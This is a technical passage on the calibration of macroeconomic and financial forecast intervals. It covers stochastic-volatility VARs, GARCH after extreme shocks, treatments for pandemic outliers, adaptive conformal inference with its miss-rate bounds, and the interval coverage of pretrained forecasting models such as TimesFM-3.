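Clark forecast four US series from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, using only the data published by each date. His main models are vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Some versions have a constant variance. Others have stochastic volatility, where the variance v(t) of a shock follows

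ln v(t) = ln v(t−1) + u(t),

with u(t) an independent Gaussian disturbance. In a GARCH model past shocks determine the variance exactly, but here the variance has a random disturbance of its own, so the forecaster has to estimate its whole path. It also has no long-run level. After a lasting fall it can stay low, whereas a GARCH model fitted to both periods would forecast a drift back towards an average of the two.

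The table gives the coverage of 70% intervals one quarter ahead.

| | Constant variance, data from 1961 | Constant variance, last 20 years | Stochastic volatility, data from 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 88.4% | 85.3% | 70.5% |
| Unemployment | 86.3% | 84.2% | 70.5% |
| Inflation | 84.2% | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7% | 90.5% | 80.0% |

If true coverage is 70%, the standard error of the coverage rate observed over 95 forecasts is 4.7 percentage points. Every rate in the first column is at least three standard errors above 70%. Stochastic volatility brings coverage almost exactly to 70% for three of the four series, but the intervals for the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate, remain too wide.

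A second check confirms that the main problem was the size of the forecast standard deviations. Clark converted each outcome into the number of standard deviations it would represent if the forecast distribution were Gaussian. These values should have a variance of 1. For GDP growth, the variance was 0.44 when the model assumed a constant variance, so the stated standard deviation was about 1.5 times too large. A Gaussian 70% interval that is too wide by that factor covers 88% of outcomes, almost the figure in the table. With stochastic volatility, the variance was 0.85.

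Stochastic volatility also improved the intervals from single-variable autoregressions, reducing one-quarter coverage from 86–95% to 65–73%.

Intervals that are too wide can also hide a biased mean. One constant-variance model's two-year-ahead forecasts of the federal funds rate were on average 1.25 percentage points too high, yet its intervals covered 70.5% of outcomes, close to the nominal rate. Because of the bias, 27.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it. With stochastic volatility and data from 1961 onward, coverage at that horizon was 56.8%, although these forecasts overlap so much that the shortfall could be chance.

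Assuming a constant variance seems to distort coverage less when the target is an average over many years, which usually includes both calm and turbulent periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested 68% intervals on 136 annual series, each covering roughly 150 years. For series that return to a mean, half of the coverage rates from a first-order autoregression were between 61% and 80% for ten-year averages, and between 53% and 78% for 25-year averages. None of the six models tested was reliable at 50 years.

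### One extreme shock

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly fall. Forecasters then had to decide how uncertain their forecasts for May were.

Take a GARCH(1,1) model with α = 0.1, β = 0.88 and a long-run variance of 1, so that ω = 0.02. If the variance is at its long-run level and a shock of 8 standard deviations arrives, the next variance is

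0.02 + 0.1 × 64 + 0.88 × 1 = 7.3.

The standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.7, which increases the half-width of the Gaussian 95% interval from 1.96 to 5.30. In forecasts made at this point, the excess variance of 6.3 is multiplied by α + β = 0.98 each period, so it takes ln 0.5/ln 0.98 ≈ 34 periods to halve, or nearly three years with monthly data.

The forecaster can revise this as new data arrive. If later shocks return at once to a variance of 1, the excess is multiplied on average by β = 0.88 each period, so it halves in five or six periods.

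| Periods after the shock | Standard deviation forecast just after the shock | Typical standard deviation after updating, if calm returns at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| 12 | 2.46 | 1.59 |
| 35 | 2.04 | 1.04 |

Even with updating, the 95% interval 12 periods after the shock would cover 99.8% of outcomes. In a stochastic volatility model like Clark's, the variance forecast made just after the shock stays high even longer, because the variance does not revert to a long-run level.

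All this assumes that the shock is evidence that the variance has changed. The shock could instead be a single draw from a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance as before, in which case the next interval should be no wider than the last. Both explanations fit the observation, so the next interval depends on the probability the forecaster gives to each. The table assumes that the next outcome is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2.7 if the change lasts and 1 if it does not.

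| Probability of a lasting change | Half-width of the next 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.96 |
| 10% | 2.44 |
| 50% | 4.44 |
| 100% | 5.30 |

The next observations help to show whether the standard deviation has risen or the first large shock was a one-off. A shock of size 4 is about 370 times as likely under the larger standard deviation as under the smaller one, while a shock of size 1 is only 1.8 times as likely under the smaller one. A second large shock is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a rise, but it takes about ten ordinary months to give equally strong evidence of a one-off.

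### Rescaling the pandemic months

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used the fact that everyone knew when the disturbance began. They fitted a vector autoregression to monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, and multiplied all its shocks by a factor s. The factor is 1 before March 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. From then on it decays, so that k months after May

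s = 1 + (s(May) − 1)ρᵏ.

The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May 2020. To estimate the coefficients, Lenza and Primiceri divided each month's data by its factor, so April got about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. When they gave the three months full weight, the estimated responses to a shock became explosive.

The data ended in May, so they contained no information about the rate of decay. Lenza and Primiceri assumed a prior distribution for ρ with its peak at 0.8, a decay of 20% a month, and a standard deviation of 0.2. Other values well within that range give very different intervals. With a May factor of 20, the standard deviation of a month's shock, as a multiple of its pre-pandemic level, would be:

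| | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| December 2020 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| June 2021 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

Many forecasters wanted to delete the pandemic months. Lenza and Primiceri found this acceptable for estimating the coefficients, which came out much the same as with rescaling. They rejected it for forecasting because it "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The outcomes were not yet known, so they based this on the resulting intervals looking implausibly narrow. In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote instead that deletion "may underestimate uncertainty".

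### Letting the data identify the outliers

Rescaling needs a known date and treats all variables alike. In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) instead estimate which observations are outliers, separately for each of 16 monthly US series that begin in 1959. They start from stochastic volatility and multiply each shock by a factor that affects only that month. The factor is usually 1, but with a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20. They assume a priori that one such outlier occurs every four years. In a second version, they also give the shocks Student t tails and assume a large outlier only once in ten years.

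For annualized payroll growth, the treatments gave very different estimates of the peak standard deviation, in April 2020.

| Treatment | Standard deviation in April 2020 | Part expected to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility only | About 60 points | About 60 |
| With outliers and t tails | About 90 points | About 12 |
| Outliers treated as missing | Not applicable | About 8 |

The model with outliers and t tails had the largest standard deviation for April and much narrower intervals for later months than the model with stochastic volatility alone. The two models' point forecasts for May were similar, falls of 20.1% and 17.8% at an annual rate. A constant-variance model forecast a fall of 136%, because the extreme months had distorted its coefficients.

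In the last row, Carriero and colleagues treated any observation more than five interquartile ranges from its series' median as missing. This also keeps the outlier out of the values from which the forecast starts. In the first section's autoregression, which has a coefficient of 0.8, a one-month disturbance of 8 would otherwise move the next forecast by 6.4.

Twelve pandemic months are too few to measure coverage. Carriero and colleagues compared log scores instead. Each month's score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed outcome. The table shows total scores relative to stochastic volatility alone, and higher is better.

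| Treatment | March 2020 to February 2021 | July 2020 to February 2021 | 1985–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large outliers | +232.6 | −1.4 | −9.7 |
| Large outliers and t tails | +225.3 | +3.2 | −41.9 |
| Outliers treated as missing | −739.5 | −66.2 | −6.6 |
| Constant variance | −8,167.4 | −617.9 | −385.4 |

Deleting the outliers made the forecasts worse because the next months were extreme too. In the GARCH example, a second shock of 8 reduces the log score by 32 if the standard deviation is still 1, but by only 5.4 if it has risen to 2.7. If the second shock is 1 instead, the wider forecast scores only 0.6 lower than the narrow one. The log score therefore falls much more when a forecast is too narrow for a large shock than when it is too wide for an ordinary one. A forecaster who cares mainly about width in normal months might rank the treatments differently.

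The outlier models gained almost all of their advantage in four months, March to June 2020. From 1985 to 2007, stochastic volatility alone scored best. Carriero and colleagues still recommend the outlier model with t tails because it forecast better at long horizons between 1975 and 2017, although the simpler outlier model scored higher overall. Two years ahead, the t-tailed version improved a general measure of distribution forecasts by up to 15% compared with stochastic volatility alone.

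Hartwig (2024), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, also found that the data favoured a rare event over a persistent increase in volatility. In a working version, Hartwig reported that a changing variance without heavy tails could give imprecise forecast distributions during the pandemic. The Lenza–Primiceri method gave somewhat wider distributions that changed sharply from quarter to quarter. An extreme fall may also point to asymmetric shocks, which Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues, in *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts*, allow for by combining stochastic volatility with a skewed t distribution.

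### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compares 19 models by log score on forecasts made after the first pandemic shock. The forecasts cover ten quarterly US series from the end of 2020, with data to the third quarter of 2025. These are the average one-quarter-ahead scores for two families of models, where higher is again better.

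| Variance and shocks | Separate variance for each equation | One common variance factor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, Gaussian | −15.08 | −17.13 |
| Constant, Student t | −14.11 | −15.37 |
| Stochastic volatility, Gaussian | −13.21 | −15.07 |
| Stochastic volatility, Student t | −13.41 | −15.32 |

Heavy tails helped considerably when the variance was constant. When the variance could change, the Gaussian version scored slightly better at this horizon in all six pairs of models. This is some evidence that a changing variance mattered more after 2020 than the shape of the shocks.

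The Lenza–Primiceri rescaling did not help in this period. It scored −16.19 one quarter ahead and −18.76 one year ahead, while a constant-variance model from the same software package scored −15.94 and −17.80. These scores don't show whether the rescaled model's intervals were too wide. They also don't test the method in the months it was designed for, since the forecasts begin after the worst of the disruption.

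Letting the variance change over time does not guarantee correct coverage either. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) applies Christoffersen's tests to 68% forecast intervals eight quarters ahead, from models whose coefficients and variances both change. The coverage statistics are at least 13.8 for real GDP and 21.0 for inflation, far above the critical value. But forecasts eight quarters ahead overlap, so their misses cluster even when the intervals are right, and the usual critical value is too low. A large statistic can also come from either too many misses or too few.

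Rankings of these models can depend on very few dates. Shang and colleagues have only 19 one-quarter forecasts. In a related comparison in *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (Shang and Woźniak, 2026), one model whose variance switches between two levels had relatively poor forecast distributions because of its results in March 2020, April 2020 and March 2021.

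## Stock volatility through the 2008 crisis: widths set from recent misses

Forecasters in 2020 had to decide whether one extreme month had changed the variance. A forecaster can avoid that decision by widening the next interval after a miss and narrowing it after a hit. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed this idea into a method with a guarantee on the average miss rate and tested it on stock prices through the 2008 financial crisis. Their method builds on conformal calibration, which sets the width of an interval from the sizes of past forecast errors.

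### Calibrating on past forecast errors

Conformal calibration, a framework developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, needs a forecasting model and some past outcomes that the forecaster did not use to fit it. In this section α is the target miss rate, not a GARCH coefficient. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Forecast each of the n outcomes in the other part, and score each forecast by the size of its error.
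3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Extend the interval by that score on each side of the new forecast.

If the forecaster divides each error by its forecast standard deviation, the k-th smallest score replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. The method works with any model, including the pretrained ones in the next section.

The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. If no scores are tied, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the outcome if that rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). With 99 old scores and α = 0.1, k is 90 and coverage is exactly 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

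The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on the model being right. A poor model produces large scores and therefore wide intervals.

The probability averages over possible sets of old scores as well as over the new outcome. With 99 independent scores, the coverage of later outcomes varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a 95% interval, k exceeds n when there are fewer than 19 old scores, and only an infinite interval then has the guarantee.

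Time series rarely satisfy the condition, because the order of the scores carries information. In the earlier series that is half calm and half turbulent, if all the old scores come from the calm half, the 90% interval is ±0.82 and covers only 47% of outcomes once the turbulent half begins.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès forecast the squared daily return of a stock, V(t), which they call realized volatility. For each date they fit a GARCH(1,1) model with Gaussian shocks to the previous 1,250 returns, about five years of data. The model's variance forecast σ²(t) is the point forecast of V(t), and the score is the relative error

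S(t) = |V(t) − σ²(t)|/σ²(t).

If Q is the chosen quantile of the last 1,250 scores, the interval runs from σ²(t)(1 − Q) to σ²(t)(1 + Q). When the model is right, V(t)/σ²(t) is the square of a Gaussian shock and the 90% quantile of the score is 1.71. The lower limit is then negative and excludes nothing, so the interval contains V(t) exactly when the return is within √2.71 = 1.645 standard deviations of zero. This is equivalent to the ordinary 90% interval for the return, except that past scores set the multiplier.

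The fixed version of the method always uses the 90% quantile of the scores. The adaptive version uses the 1 − α(t) quantile, where α(t) is a working miss rate that starts at α = 0.1 and changes after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. A miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss.

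They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years. If misses were independent and each day had a 10% chance of one, coverage in such a window would have a standard error of 1.3 points. The adaptive version stayed within the range that independent misses would produce, while the fixed version strayed far from 90%.

One of the stocks was Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that the US government took over in September 2008. During the crisis, the fixed-level intervals' coverage of its volatility fell, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage near 90%. Gibbs and Candès plot the coverage but do not state how far it fell for the fixed-level intervals. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison from 12 because the fixed-level intervals clearly failed on them, so the comparison overstates how often such intervals fail. The adaptive intervals performed well on all 12.

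The fixed version responds to a crisis as new scores enter its pool, but slowly, because a month of crisis scores makes up less than 2% of a pool of 1,250.

The adaptive version also takes time to adjust. If the shocks are Gaussian and the forecast standard deviation suddenly becomes 20% too small and stays that way, coverage of the nominal 90% interval falls to 81%. The working rate has to fall from 0.1 to 0.04 to restore 90% coverage. With γ = 0.005 and an unchanged pool of scores, the rate gets halfway there in about 90 trading days.

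### A bound on the average miss rate

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T dates,

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × [αT − number of misses].

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

average miss rate − α = [α(1) − α(T+1)]/(γT).

The right side is small in a long series if α(T+1) cannot wander off, and the update rule prevents that. When the working rate falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite, a miss is impossible and the rate must rise. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty, a miss is certain and the rate must fall. Each step is smaller than γ, so the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

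|average miss rate − α| ≤ [max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ]/(γT).

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T) = 181/T. That is 0.36 after 500 dates and 0.036 after 5,000. The bound at 500 dates is very loose, since it allows a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 46%.

The limit on excess misses is much tighter than the formula suggests. Excess misses lower the working rate, which starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005. Dividing this distance by γ shows that the number of misses can never exceed the intended number by more than 21, however long the series. After 500 dates, the miss rate is therefore at most 14.2%. The formula gives a looser bound because it also covers the case of too few misses.

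This tighter limit applies only when counting from the start of the series. If the working rate has drifted up to, say, 0.3 after a long calm period, the next 500 days could contain 61 extra misses, for a miss rate of 22%.

A larger step size gives a tighter bound but makes the intervals less stable:

| Step size γ | Bound after 500 dates | Bound after 5,000 dates | Misses in a row, from 0.1, that make the interval infinite |
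|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No limit | 0.180 | 112 |
| 0.005 | 0.362 | 0.036 | 23 |
| 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 1 |

With γ = 0.128, a single miss makes the next two intervals infinite. These always contain the outcome, so they raise average coverage without giving the user any information.

The derivation uses no property of the data or the model, so the bound holds even for a useless forecaster. It applies only to average coverage, not conditional coverage.

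### Why the conditional variance still matters

Gibbs and Candès repeated the stock test with raw scores, |V(t) − σ²(t)|, which are not divided by the forecast variance. With the same step size, the adaptive version's coverage swung much further from 90%.

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, explain the difference between the normalized and raw scores. If the GARCH model is right, the normalized score depends only on the squared Gaussian shock and has the same distribution every day. The raw score is the normalized score multiplied by σ²(t), so its distribution changes whenever the variance does.

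Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm years and 3% in a crisis, and the GARCH forecast gets both right. Raw scores from the calm years have a 90% quantile of 1.71, in squared percentage points. In the crisis the variance forecast is 9, so the interval for the squared return runs from 7.3 to 10.7. It contains the outcome only if the return is between 2.7% and 3.3% in absolute value, which happens 9% of the time. The normalized score gives an interval from 0 to 24.4, which contains the outcome 90% of the time. Adaptive updating would restore the raw score's coverage only after about 20 misses.

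A variance model also reacts faster than the update does. With Gaussian shocks, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval by 1.3%. In the GARCH example from the first section, a shock of 3 widens the next interval by 22%. Oancea's comparison of changing and constant scales, described earlier, is consistent with this.

Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, combine conformal calibration with a fuller model of the errors. They average the forecasts of several models, none of which has to be right, and test possible values of the next outcome one at a time:

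1. Add the candidate value to the data as if it had occurred, and re-estimate all the models and their weights.
2. Compute the residuals of the averaged forecast for every date, including the new one.
3. Fit a first-order autoregression with a GARCH(1,1) variance to these residuals. Subtract the predictable part of each residual and divide by its conditional standard deviation.
4. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of the standardized residuals, counting its own, are at least as large in size as its own.

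The interval contains the candidate values that are kept. With 100 past observations and α = 0.1, a candidate is kept if at least ten past standardized residuals equal or exceed its own.

Residuals are usually smaller than forecast errors, as the forecasting competitions showed. Here the estimation also includes the candidate value, so fitting shrinks its residual along with the others and the comparison between them stays fair.

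These intervals have correct coverage in large samples if the series is stationary. A stationary series can have calm and turbulent spells but not a lasting break. Qu and colleagues point out that constant means, variances and covariances would not be enough, because the tails of the next outcome's distribution could still differ from those of past outcomes.

They ran simulations that imitate forecasts of the equity premium, the return on stocks above that on safe assets. Coverage was close to nominal with 100 observations and closer with 200, and standardizing did not make the intervals much wider. Their method needs a stationary series but can follow a changing variance from the first forecast. The adaptive update does not need stationarity, but it guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

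### Choosing the step size

A larger step size lets the working rate follow changes in the data more quickly, but also makes it react more to chance misses. Gibbs and Candès describe this trade-off with a second bound, on the gap between α and the true miss probability at a given date. They assume that a hidden state drives the data. They also assume that the forecaster never refits the model or updates the pool of scores, a condition their own stock test does not meet.

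Let δ be the average change, from one date to the next, in the working rate that would give exactly the intended miss probability. In the simplest case, the mean squared gap is at most

(1 + γ)δ/γ + γ/2.

The first term falls as γ grows and the second rises, and the sum is smallest at about γ = √(2δ). If δ = 0.0001, the best step size is 0.014 and the mean squared gap is at most 0.0142. A typical gap could then be as large as 12 percentage points, so the bound is far from guaranteeing conditional coverage. It is more useful for choosing the step size, which should grow with the square root of the speed of change.

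A forecaster does not know δ, and it may itself change. In their second paper, Gibbs and Candès therefore run eight copies of the update in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and average their working rates. The weights depend on how well each copy has done recently:

1. After each outcome, find β, the largest miss rate whose interval would still have contained it. An outcome far from the forecast has a small β.
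2. Charge each copy a loss. If its working rate a was above β, its interval missed and the loss is 0.9(a − β). Otherwise the loss is 0.1(β − a).
3. Reduce the weight of each copy by a factor that depends on its loss.
4. Share a small part of the total weight equally among all the copies, so that none drops out for good.

This is the loss that quantile regression uses, applied to miss rates. For example, a copy with a working rate of 0.1 has a loss of 0.063 on an outcome with β = 0.03 and 0.04 on one with β = 0.5.

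On the Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae shares, coverage stayed near 90% with both normalized and raw scores, without manual tuning. A competing method by Margaux Zaffran and colleagues, which gives old and recent losses similar importance, did almost as well. It was slow to react only when Fannie Mae's volatility rose sharply near the 2009 crisis. Faster adaptation means that the average miss rate need not converge exactly to α, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples.

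Osbert Bastani and colleagues objected that such methods may reach the right average coverage only by overcorrecting, alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow. Coverage would then be too high on dates with a small working rate and too low on dates with a large one. To check this, Gibbs and Candès grouped the stock dates by working rate and found coverage close to 90% in most groups. This is better evidence than the average alone, but it uses only one variable, whereas tests of conditional coverage can also use past misses and the forecast volatility.

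### When the outcome arrives late

The update needs to know whether the last interval missed. The importer who forecasts an exchange rate 20 days ahead learns that only after 20 days. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study this case. With a delay of d dates, the update becomes

α(t+d) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

With d = 5, the working rate for date 6 depends on date 1, the rate for date 7 on date 2, and so on. The rule therefore splits into d separate sequences, each following the ordinary update with only T/d outcomes. This makes the bound on the average d times as large. With d = 20, γ = 0.005 and 5,000 dates, it rises from 0.036 to 0.72, which is too large to be useful. The limit on extra misses rises from 21 to 420, which allows a miss rate of up to 18.4%.

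Delay matters less if volatility changes slowly. El Halabi and Brandt simulated errors from GARCH(1,1) processes and defined the memory of a process as the number of steps until about 37% of a change in variance remains. The memory is about 20 steps when the two GARCH coefficients add up to 0.95 and about 100 steps when they add up to 0.99.

When the sum was 0.99, unscaled 90% intervals had an average interval score of 3.86 at a delay of one step and 4.59 at 40 steps. The score was about 4.15 for independent Gaussian errors with the same variance.

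Dividing past errors by their standard deviations and multiplying the new interval by today's standard deviation generally improved the score when the delay was shorter than the memory. With a sum of 0.99, this scaling made the score worse at a delay of 100 steps and worse still at 300, because today's standard deviation is a poor predictor of volatility that far ahead. When El Halabi and Brandt instead scaled the interval by the standard deviation on the target date, the score was about 20% better than without scaling, even at 300 steps.

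These results rely on the true standard deviations, which are known only in a simulation, so real gains would be smaller. They suggest that better forecasts of the later standard deviation could recover part of the benefit. An obvious candidate is the formula for v(k) in the section on several steps ahead. At 100 steps, it would keep only 37% of the gap between today's variance and the long-run variance, while scaling by today's standard deviation keeps all of it.

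### A separate level for each tail

A score based on the size of the error ignores its direction, so the misses can all fall on one side, as they did with the exponential shock in the calculated case. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* deals with this by running the adaptive update twice, with one working rate that responds only to outcomes below the lower limit and another that responds only to outcomes above the upper limit. Each limit is computed from signed errors.

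The bound on the average miss rate then holds in each tail. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, misses on either side exceed the intended number by at most 11.

The paper's simulations include a first-order autoregression whose shocks are heavy-tailed and strongly skewed downwards. The target was 90% coverage, with 5% of outcomes missed on each side. These are averages over 500 series of 3,000 observations:

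| Method | Misses below | Misses above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interval | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.02 |
| Adaptive conformal, one working rate | 9.9% | 0.0% | 2.23 |
| Adaptive conformal, one rate for each tail | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.63 |

With a single working rate, coverage is almost exactly 90%, but outcomes fall below the interval twice as often as intended. Using separate rates for the lower and upper ends corrects this. The intervals become 18% wider but are still 13% narrower than the Gaussian ones.

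The paper also tests the method on three exchange-traded funds, which track the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100 with leverage, and American energy companies. The forecasts came from a GARCH model with Student t shocks, and the target was for 10% of returns to fall below the lower limit. For all three funds, returns fell below that limit too often, both with the GARCH model alone and with a single working rate. Separate rates came closest to the target and gave slightly wider intervals during market stress, such as in spring 2020.

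## Pretrained forecasting models and classical formulas in tests of 2025 and 2026

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts an interval after each miss, but it still needs a forecasting model. Most models described so far are estimated afresh for each series, but *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) defines a pretrained forecasting model as one trained on data from several fields that can forecast an unseen series without retraining.

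Google Research released TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model, on 31 August 2026. It is a neural network with about 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion data points that include Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, and TimesFM-3 had the best score among them.

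### Quantiles without a variance equation

For each future date, TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles of the outcome, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. The median is its point forecast, and the 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% interval. The network has no equation for σ(t) and no stated distribution for z(t).

Such networks learn quantiles with the same loss as quantile regression, described in the exchange-rate section. Engle and Manganelli minimized it for one series at a time, whereas the developers of a pretrained model minimize it over millions. For t0, Meyer and colleagues' own model, training works as follows:

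1. Rescale each series by its mean and standard deviation up to that date, and cut it into blocks of 32 values.
2. From each block and those before it, have the network predict the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of the next 32 values.
3. Compute the quantile loss of these predictions against the actual values.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the average loss, and repeat.

The loss is lowest when 10% of the next values fall below the predicted 10% quantile, counted across all training series with a similar past. The network can therefore learn to widen its intervals after a volatile period. But the 10% is an average over the training series, and a new series may behave differently.

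The training also gives no information about the far tails because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover quantiles outside the 10% and 90% levels. A forecaster who wants a 95% interval from TimesFM-3 has to extrapolate, and the accuracy of the result again depends on the shape of the shocks. Suppose the network's 10% and 90% quantiles are exactly right for a Student t shock with 5 degrees of freedom. Extrapolating from them with Gaussian multipliers gives a nominal 95% interval that covers 92.6% of outcomes and a nominal 99% interval that covers 96.9%.

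Some pretrained models do assume a distribution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts pretrained models into four groups by what they output. Models like TimesFM output quantiles. Others output the parameters of a density such as the Student t, the probabilities of a fixed set of value ranges, or simulated future paths.

### Nine known processes

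Real data make an unreliable test, because a pretrained model may have been trained on them. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) therefore used new series generated from nine known processes. There were 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 in all. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods included AutoARIMA and AutoETS, which automatically select an ARIMA model and an exponential smoothing model.

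The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals, averaged over the four lengths. The last column gives the assumption that fails even for the better suited of the two classical families.

| Process | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | Failing assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order autoregression | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% | None |
| Autoregression with a moving-average term | 81.7% | 76.6% | 87.4% | None |
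| ARIMA process with drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% | None |
| Seasonal ARIMA process | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | None |
| Smoothing process with trend and seasons | 81.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | None |
| Level with a sudden break | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | Constant variance |
| Growth that levels off | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% | Mean |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | Gaussian shocks |
| Autoregression with GARCH shocks | 80.7% | 76.0% | 82.5% | Constant variance |
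| Average | 81.4% | 79.4% | 79.0% | |

In the test with a break, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the observed data. The jump inflated the variance estimated by the classical methods, so their intervals covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes, depending on the method and the length.

The noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the jump is 20. Between jumps, the level drifts by random steps with variance 0.25. A model with one variance for all dates treats the jump as another random step. In a series of 200 observations, this adds roughly 20²/200 = 2 to the estimated variance of the steps, making it nine times too large. Twelve steps ahead, the model's forecast standard deviation would be about 5.8, while the standard deviation of its errors would be about 2.9. Its 80% interval would therefore be twice as wide as it should be and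 would cover about 99% of outcomes.

TimesFM-3's intervals had 82.8% to 88.9% coverage and were about half as wide. The artificial series in its training data may have included similar jumps, but Ebrahim and colleagues stress that they cannot explain the network's behaviour with their design.

On the series with GARCH shocks, AutoARIMA's intervals covered 76.0% of outcomes, compared with 77.7% for the autoregression with constant variance, so the changing variance explains little of the shortfall in average coverage. It matters more on individual dates. One step ahead, an 80% interval based on the long-run variance covers 63% of outcomes when the current variance is twice its long-run level and 93% when it is half that level. The 200 series end at different levels of variance, so these errors partly cancel when coverage is averaged.

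**Intermittent demand.** If demand is zero in 70% of periods and otherwise 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 4, it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.54. The Gaussian 80% interval then runs from −1.75 to 4.75 and covers 83% of outcomes, close to what AutoARIMA achieved. But demand cannot be negative, so all the misses lie above the interval, where 17% of outcomes fall instead of the intended 10%.

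TimesFM-3's quantiles had a loss about 15% lower than the classical methods' quantiles. But the quantiles of each series' own past values did slightly better than TimesFM-3's at every length.

The low coverage elsewhere has a different cause. Five of the processes have Gaussian shocks with constant variance and a mean equation that one of the classical families can represent, but the forecaster still has to choose and estimate the model. With 24 observations (two seasonal cycles), AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model for either seasonal process, so its conditional mean was wrong.

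Ebrahim and colleagues also reran the simulation with Student t shocks, but they report only the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Errors that cancel in an average

AutoARIMA's average coverage of 79.4% is close to nominal because intervals that are far too wide for the break process offset intervals that are too narrow for most of the other processes. Without the break process, the average falls to 77.0%.

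The same thing happens with TimesFM-3. Averaged over the nine processes, its coverage stayed between 80.2% and 83.4% at every length. Across the 36 combinations of process and length, it ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%, so a user with a single series can get coverage far from the average.

Averaging the absolute deviations from 80% keeps deviations above and below 80% from cancelling out. Over the 36 combinations, the average deviation was 4.7 points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for AutoARIMA and 10.1 for AutoETS. Part of this deviation is due to chance, because each combination has only 200 series. The standard error for each combination is up to about 3.4 points, so even a perfectly calibrated method could show an average deviation of up to 2.7 points.

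The ranking is less clear on real data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and 101 US macroeconomic series. The macroeconomic forecasts cover January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends.

| Coverage of 80% intervals | M4 monthly series | US series, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 76.1% | 83.8% |
| AutoARIMA | 77.9% | 91.3% |
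| AutoETS | 78.4% | 90.8% |

The classical intervals for the US series were probably too wide for the same reason as after the break. The models used data from 2005 to 2024, which include the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. But all 101 series cover the same 18 months, so the evidence is close to a single observation.

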